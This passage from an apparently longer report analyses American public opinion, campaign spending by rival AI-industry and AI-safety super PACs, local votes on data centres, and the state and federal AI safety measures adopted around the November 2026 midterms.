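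The AI alliance resembles the split in the energy experiment because it has members from both parties but neither party's full backing. Its lists of signatories also include the kind of experts who did well in the pandemic study, so it's reasonable to expect a mixed list to divide voters less than a list from one party. But the size of the effect could be very different on AI. Bannon and Beck are commentators rather than elected politicians. Respondents in an experiment read every endorsement, while most voters never see the signatures. Republicans would also hear the president arguing against the alliance's position.

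The effect can matter only where there is a partisan gap to reduce. Democrats and Republicans already agree that companies should show control before building smarter-than-human AI, so an endorsement from both sides can't bring them much closer. A temporary ban, with its 17-point gap, would be a better test. Researchers could show half of the respondents a proposal with mixed endorsers and the other half the same proposal with none, then compare the party gap in each half. With 2,000 people, or about 500 in each combination of party and version, the margin of error on the change in the gap would be:

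1.96 × √( 4 × 0.25 / 500 ) = 0.088, or about 9 points

Even if the endorsements halved the gap, a study of that size would probably miss it.

The alliance may lose its bipartisan label before anyone runs the experiment. If Trahan takes the FRONTIER Act forward without Obernolte, Republican voters will hear about it as a Democratic bill. In both studies, proposals from a single party divided people most.

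## Voters, campaign money and what lawmakers did

The left-right alliance and most voters agree that government should do more about AI, but this agreement has produced few laws. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, after a campaign in which candidates attacked data centres. Two rival political networks, both funded largely by people with financial stakes in AI, spent over $110 million during the campaign. Where people could vote directly on data centres, they nearly always restricted them. So far, voters have got some state laws and a voluntary federal accord on advanced AI, and almost nothing on superintelligence.

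### Why a majority may not get a law

When few voters choose a candidate based on an issue, legislators can ignore majority opinion on it, and can even lose votes by siding with the majority. Suppose 70% of voters favour a bill but would choose the same candidate either way, while 2% oppose it and would switch candidates over it. A legislator who supports the bill would then lose votes.

Parties also have less reason to push an issue when voters don't clearly trust one party more to handle it. In AP-NORC's September poll, the largest group trusted neither party on AI, and the Democrats' two-point lead was within the margin of error, so neither party could expect to gain much by making AI a main theme.

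Opponents of regulation are well organised, and they have an easier job because they only need to stop a bill once. A veto point is any stage at which someone can do this. A federal AI bill normally has to get through a committee, the House, the Senate and the president's desk. If it had a 70% chance at each of these four stages, and the chances were independent, its overall chance would be:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24, or 24%

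The chances aren't independent, since a bill popular in the House will often be popular in the Senate too. But the calculation shows why supporters can be ahead at every stage and still lose. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* quotes Jesse Hunt, spokesman for a network that opposes strict rules, as saying that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". He meant this as advice to build a broad coalition, but his donors can also work out from it how many senators they need on their side.

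### Does American policy follow average opinion?

Political scientists disagree about how much ordinary opinion matters even on familiar subjects. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. They estimated support at the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile, counted which powerful interest groups were for or against each change, and checked whether government adopted it within four years. Their model was roughly:

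chance of adoption = baseline + *a* × (middle-income support) + *b* × (affluent support) + *c* × (interest-group support)

Gilens and Page estimated coefficients of 0.03 for the preferences of average citizens, 0.76 for those of affluent people and 0.56 for those of interest groups. Once they accounted for what affluent people and interest groups wanted, adding the average citizen's preferences hardly improved their predictions of which policies were adopted.

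The best-known objection is that the two income groups rarely disagree. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalysed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that majorities of middle-income and affluent Americans agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and middle-income Americans 47%. With so few cases, that six-point gap could easily be due to chance. Omar Bashir (2015) criticised the statistics and pointed out that the whole model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Peter Enns (2015) argued that both groups tend to rank proposals in the same order even when their levels of support differ, so a government that follows one will mostly follow the other.

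Gilens and Page reply that average citizens who get what the rich also want have "democracy by coincidence", which they could lose whenever the two groups' interests diverge. This is a fair point about power, but the critics' count is reassuring for someone trying to predict whether a popular bill will pass, because it means the rich seldom oppose the majority.

The less disputed part of the data, which is more useful for AI, shows that when 80% of the public favoured a change, government adopted it within four years only about 43% of the time. The AI Policy Institute found 82% support for holding off on smarter-than-human systems. By that record, a proposal with that much support would be slightly more likely to fail than to pass. A four-year window for the *Statement on Superintelligence* runs until October 2029, so the absence of a ban by December 2026 is weak evidence that there will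 never be one. None of the 1,779 proposals in the data concerned advanced AI, and a prohibition would be a much larger change than most of them.

### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

Few voters put AI first. In Ipsos's August poll, at most about 7% named it as the country's most important problem. AI and data centres ranked 19th among the issues in a New York Times/Siena survey, according to *Don’t be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026), an opinion piece in The Blaze that takes the ranking from the head of a technology lobby group. Other pollsters found much the same. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan says AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" in his post-election survey of what drove people's votes.

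The NBC exit poll seems to contradict this. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% of voters in the poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. The two results come from different kinds of question. Buchanan apparently made people pick among issues, while NBC let them rate data centres separately, so a voter could call several issues major factors and still vote on the price of groceries.

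In October AP-NORC used a format somewhere between the two, and its result also fell between them. About four in ten registered voters wanted new laws on AI to be a high priority for the next Congress, compared with about eight in ten for the cost of living and seven in ten for ending the war with Iran (National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*). Four in ten is still a large share, about the same as wanted Congress to investigate the Trump administration. That gives politicians good reason to talk about AI, but much less reason to take a position on it that could lose them their seats.

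Buchanan's respondents also put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies when he asked which industries Democrats should crack down on. Their answers do not show that they voted on the issue. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said at the same Newsweek event that the voters he heard felt the world was "less and less in their control" and were not angry about any one thing AI had done.

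### Who paid for the campaign

Most of the AI money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First started a few months later to oppose it and supports stricter safeguards. Both have separate arms for Democrats and Republicans.

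| Network | Main backers | Spending, by its own or press figures | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 candidates elected, two races uncalled |
| Public First | Anthropic; its chief executive Dario Amodei and some employees | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 candidates elected |
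| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Not given separately | All 11 candidates they opposed lost |
| Protect What's Human | Future of Life Institute | $8 million by early 2026 | Backed no candidates |

Official records give lower totals. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from everyone who wanted tighter rules, up to 6 November. Her figures cover only what committees reported to the Federal Election Commission as spending for or against particular candidates. Spending on state races wouldn't appear there, and the last reports weren't due until December. By either count, the side that wanted tighter rules spent more.

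The Future of Life Institute's advertisements were about AI, not candidates. In one 60-second spot, the institute asked whether the next generation would grow up with "the friends and mentors, teachers and coaches" that shaped their parents. In another, it praised the hands that built America and ended with a call to regulate AI, according to Combs (2026), in *'Protect what's human'*. Megan Garcia, who endorsed the Pro-Human declaration, also backed the campaign. Neither spot seems to have mentioned a ban on superintelligence, which is what the institute most wants. The institute aimed the campaign at Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, TAG24 reported in March. Republican Senate candidates lost in at least three of those states, but they also lost in states where the institute ran no campaign. Nobody seems to have tested whether the advertisements changed any votes.

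### The primary that Alex Bores lost

Of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on primaries across the country, $21.3 million (42%) went to supporting or opposing one House candidate, Alex Bores, according to Sledge's (2026) analysis of federal records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Bores, a New York state legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI, and then ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Leading the Future opposed him as a warning to others.

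Public First spent about $15 million to elect Bores, and Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million to defeat him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The Israeli news site Ynet, summarizing a Politico investigation, puts his supporters' spending at $19 million, which may include allied committees. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in June.

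The industry could reasonably claim to have beaten the lawmaker who wrote a law it disliked. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district didn't get a representative who wanted less regulation. Bores later said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). He had an interest in believing this, but some later events support him. After strong objections from OpenAI's employees, Brockman dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million. The investor Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said in October that he wouldn't give again. Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

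The network then became much more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen thinks the companies had underestimated how much people hate data centres. The network may instead have preferred to buy goodwill from likely winners.

### Why 41 out of 48 is a poor guide

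Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for Leading the Future, improved its record by backing candidates who were likely to win anyway, according to White (2026) in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Its spokesman told a newsletter that its success rate was 92%.

Leading the Future's record of 41 wins looks similar. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and lost all three competitive races it entered. The most expensive was the South Carolina Senate race, where its affiliates spent between $3.2 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, to support the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline" during the campaign.

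Public First took more risks, and its results split by party. The Democrats it backed in close races mostly won. They include Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote AI laws in Colorado and California. The Republicans it backed mostly lost, with Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska as the main exception. Supporters of the left-right alliance should find this discouraging, because the network had tried to build support in both parties. All 11 candidates that Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed lost, but most were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Gage herself warns that it's hard to separate the effect of the money from the national swing to Democrats.

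Campaign money didn't reliably buy politicians' agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and then backed state AI rules that the network's donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House, has called for federal guardrails. Donors may instead get a chance to be heard while a bill is being drafted, which is harder for outsiders to see.

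### What the results owe to data centres

Data centres were far more prominent in the campaign than AI models. According to Ynet, no Democratic election advertisement mentioned them between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 cycle. Democrats who took hard lines on data centres won governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) says that voters' anger over data centres contributed to Democratic victories. An investment analyst told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

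The analyst's claim is much too strong. Suppose Buchanan is right that AI decided the votes of 1% of people. If they would otherwise have split evenly, but three-quarters voted Democratic instead, the Democrats gained a quarter of a point and the Republicans lost a quarter, moving the margin by half a point. Even if all of them had switched from Republican to Democrat, the margin would have moved by only 2 points. Trump won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024, so something else must explain most of Graham's defeat.

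Data centres may have mattered more than the 1% suggests, because some people who cited the cost of living were presumably thinking of their electricity bills. Lori Lodes, the president of the climate campaign group Climate Power, says that the issue "defined affordability" for voters. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that an exit poll paid for by her group gave Democrats a 21-point lead on AI data centres among battleground voters. Lodes has an interest in that conclusion, but the lead is so much larger than the 2-point gap on AI in September that Democrats may now have a clear advantage on data centres, even if neither party has one on AI.

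Better evidence comes from a survey of 1,000 adults in August, which the researchers described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Among people who opposed a data centre in their community, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to vote Democratic after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic traits. This doesn't show that data centres changed anyone's vote, because people who had come to dislike Trump may also have come to dislike the data centres he loudly promoted.

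The CBS exit poll gives reason to doubt a large effect. Most Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates (CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*). Many of those candidates had made that easy for them. An internal party memo encouraged candidates in close races to change their message on AI and data centres, and Mike Rogers, running for the Senate in Michigan, announced his support for a moratorium, according to The National's *Will Nabeela Syed’s data centre concerns propel her to the Illinois Senate?* (2026). Rogers still lost, as did Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, who had stopped new data-centre permits after once promising to make his state the centre of AI development.

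Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing precincts near a proposed data centre with similar precincts without one. If the swing to the Democrats was larger near the sites, data centres probably caused some of it. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

### 40 of 41 ballot measures

Voters' views were clearest when the ballot question was about data centres alone. They voted against the industry in 40 of 41 local contests. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected extra review of industrial projects, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Trackers differ slightly on the number of measures but agree on the outcome.

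The measures were on the ballot in only ten states, with 21 of them in Ohio, and ranged from outright bans to zoning rules and approval requirements, as the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* points out. Cato generally opposes regulation, but its caution against treating the measures as a national referendum is justified. Measures like these also tend to reach the ballot in places where people are already angry. Still, in the NBC exit poll, 76% of voters nationwide said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, so the local majorities weren't far out of line with national opinion.

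These votes reflect concern about data centres more than opposition to superintelligence. When the August survey asked people to explain their opposition, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills, while only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. A town that bans a data centre may delay a company slightly, but the company can build it in another county or country.

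AI in general played a smaller part in the election, and superintelligence was nearly absent. Two-thirds of voters told NBC that AI would do society more harm than good, but that doesn't show that AI affected how they voted. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia complained in his victory speech that technology tycoons "build bunkers" while warning that AI risks human extinction. That was about as close as any prominent winner came to the subject of the 2025 statement. No exit poll seems to have included a question about superintelligence, so the midterms don't measure support for a ban.

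### What governments did

| What most people told pollsters they wanted | What governments had done by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Independent safety standards for AI companies, even if this slows development | A voluntary federal accord, and AI safety laws in several states |
| Slower development | No law |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show that they control it | No law |
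| No new data centre in their own community | Dozens of local restrictions, and a pause on permits in Texas |

Governments did the most where decisions were local and people voted on them directly, and the least where a law would have to pass Congress. This is roughly the pattern to expect when few voters treat an issue as a priority and a bill can be blocked at several stages.

**The White House accord.** On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the firms to police themselves. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Incidents and warnings from inside the industry very likely helped bring it about, but the only evidence is that it came soon after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's pauses and Amodei's call for a slower pace. Nothing connects it to the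 celebrities and clergy who had signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* a year earlier. The accord may help the companies argue that a binding law is unnecessary.

The clearest test of a celebrity endorsement came in California, where it failed. In September 2024, more than 125 Hollywood figures urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047, an AI safety bill by Scott Wiener that much of the industry opposed. Newsom vetoed it within days. He then appointed a panel of experts, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener that Anthropic had endorsed. It makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. There is better evidence that the expert panel and weaker industry opposition led to SB 53 than that the Hollywood letter did, although the letter may have helped keep attention on the issue until the second attempt.

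New York's RAISE Act also requires safety plans and incident reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, which is therefore a documented influence on the final text. The act takes effect in January 2027. The industry mainly opposed it, and its campaign against Bores came too late to stop his law.

In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed what he called "the strongest AI safety accountability bill in the nation". He also paused tax incentives for new data centres while residents were complaining about noise and the environment. Public pressure may well have led to the pause, but it's less clear what led to the safety law.

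At least one bill in Congress names superintelligence. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, about three weeks before the launch of the *Statement on Superintelligence*, so the statement can't have prompted it. The bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced models. It defines "artificial superintelligence" and would have officials propose ways to prevent or manage its development, but it wouldn't prohibit superintelligence. It has not become law.

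The best-documented case of public pressure concerns data centres. The Republican memo and Abbott's pause on permits were both responses to voters, and neither needed a famous endorser. Public Citizen found that Texas was still issuing some permits during the pause, and the state then shut down the automated system that approved them.

### Do wealthy donors manufacture the movement?

Critics of AI regulation often say that a few rich people have bought the appearance of a mass movement, and they have some evidence. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, and Amodei gave $1 million to the network himself. Anthropic could benefit from rules that its competitors find harder to meet. According to Sledge, Anthropic stipulated that its donation could not be used on elections, but the donation could free up the nonprofit's other money for them. The Future of Life Institute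 also paid for many of the polls, advertisements and meetings described in earlier sections.

The other side has at least as much money. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million to political causes over the cycle, mainly to Republicans. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election. Much of that had little to do with AI, but it makes Anthropic's contribution look less overwhelming.

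Neither side is very open about where its money comes from. Leading the Future has a nonprofit arm that doesn't have to name its donors. It also routed over $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules. According to HR NEWS, the side that wants regulation has a transparency problem too.

The timing is a bigger problem for the critics. In Pew's surveys, concern about AI rose most between 2022 and 2023, at least two years before either network existed, so donors can't have manufactured it. The industry's own spending of tens of millions evidently didn't make the concern go away. Pollsters with no stake in the issue also find majorities for caution.

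Donors influenced what the movement talked about. The groups that wanted regulation did well partly by turning an abstract fear of extinction into worries about jobs, children and data centres, as Ynet describes. This is ordinary politics, and the worries were real, but it means that some donors who care most about superintelligence helped to elect people who promised voters something else. Representative Valerie Foushee, one of Public First's main beneficiaries, said after the election that she would regulate chatbots and demand transparency from AI companies, but she didn't mention a ban.
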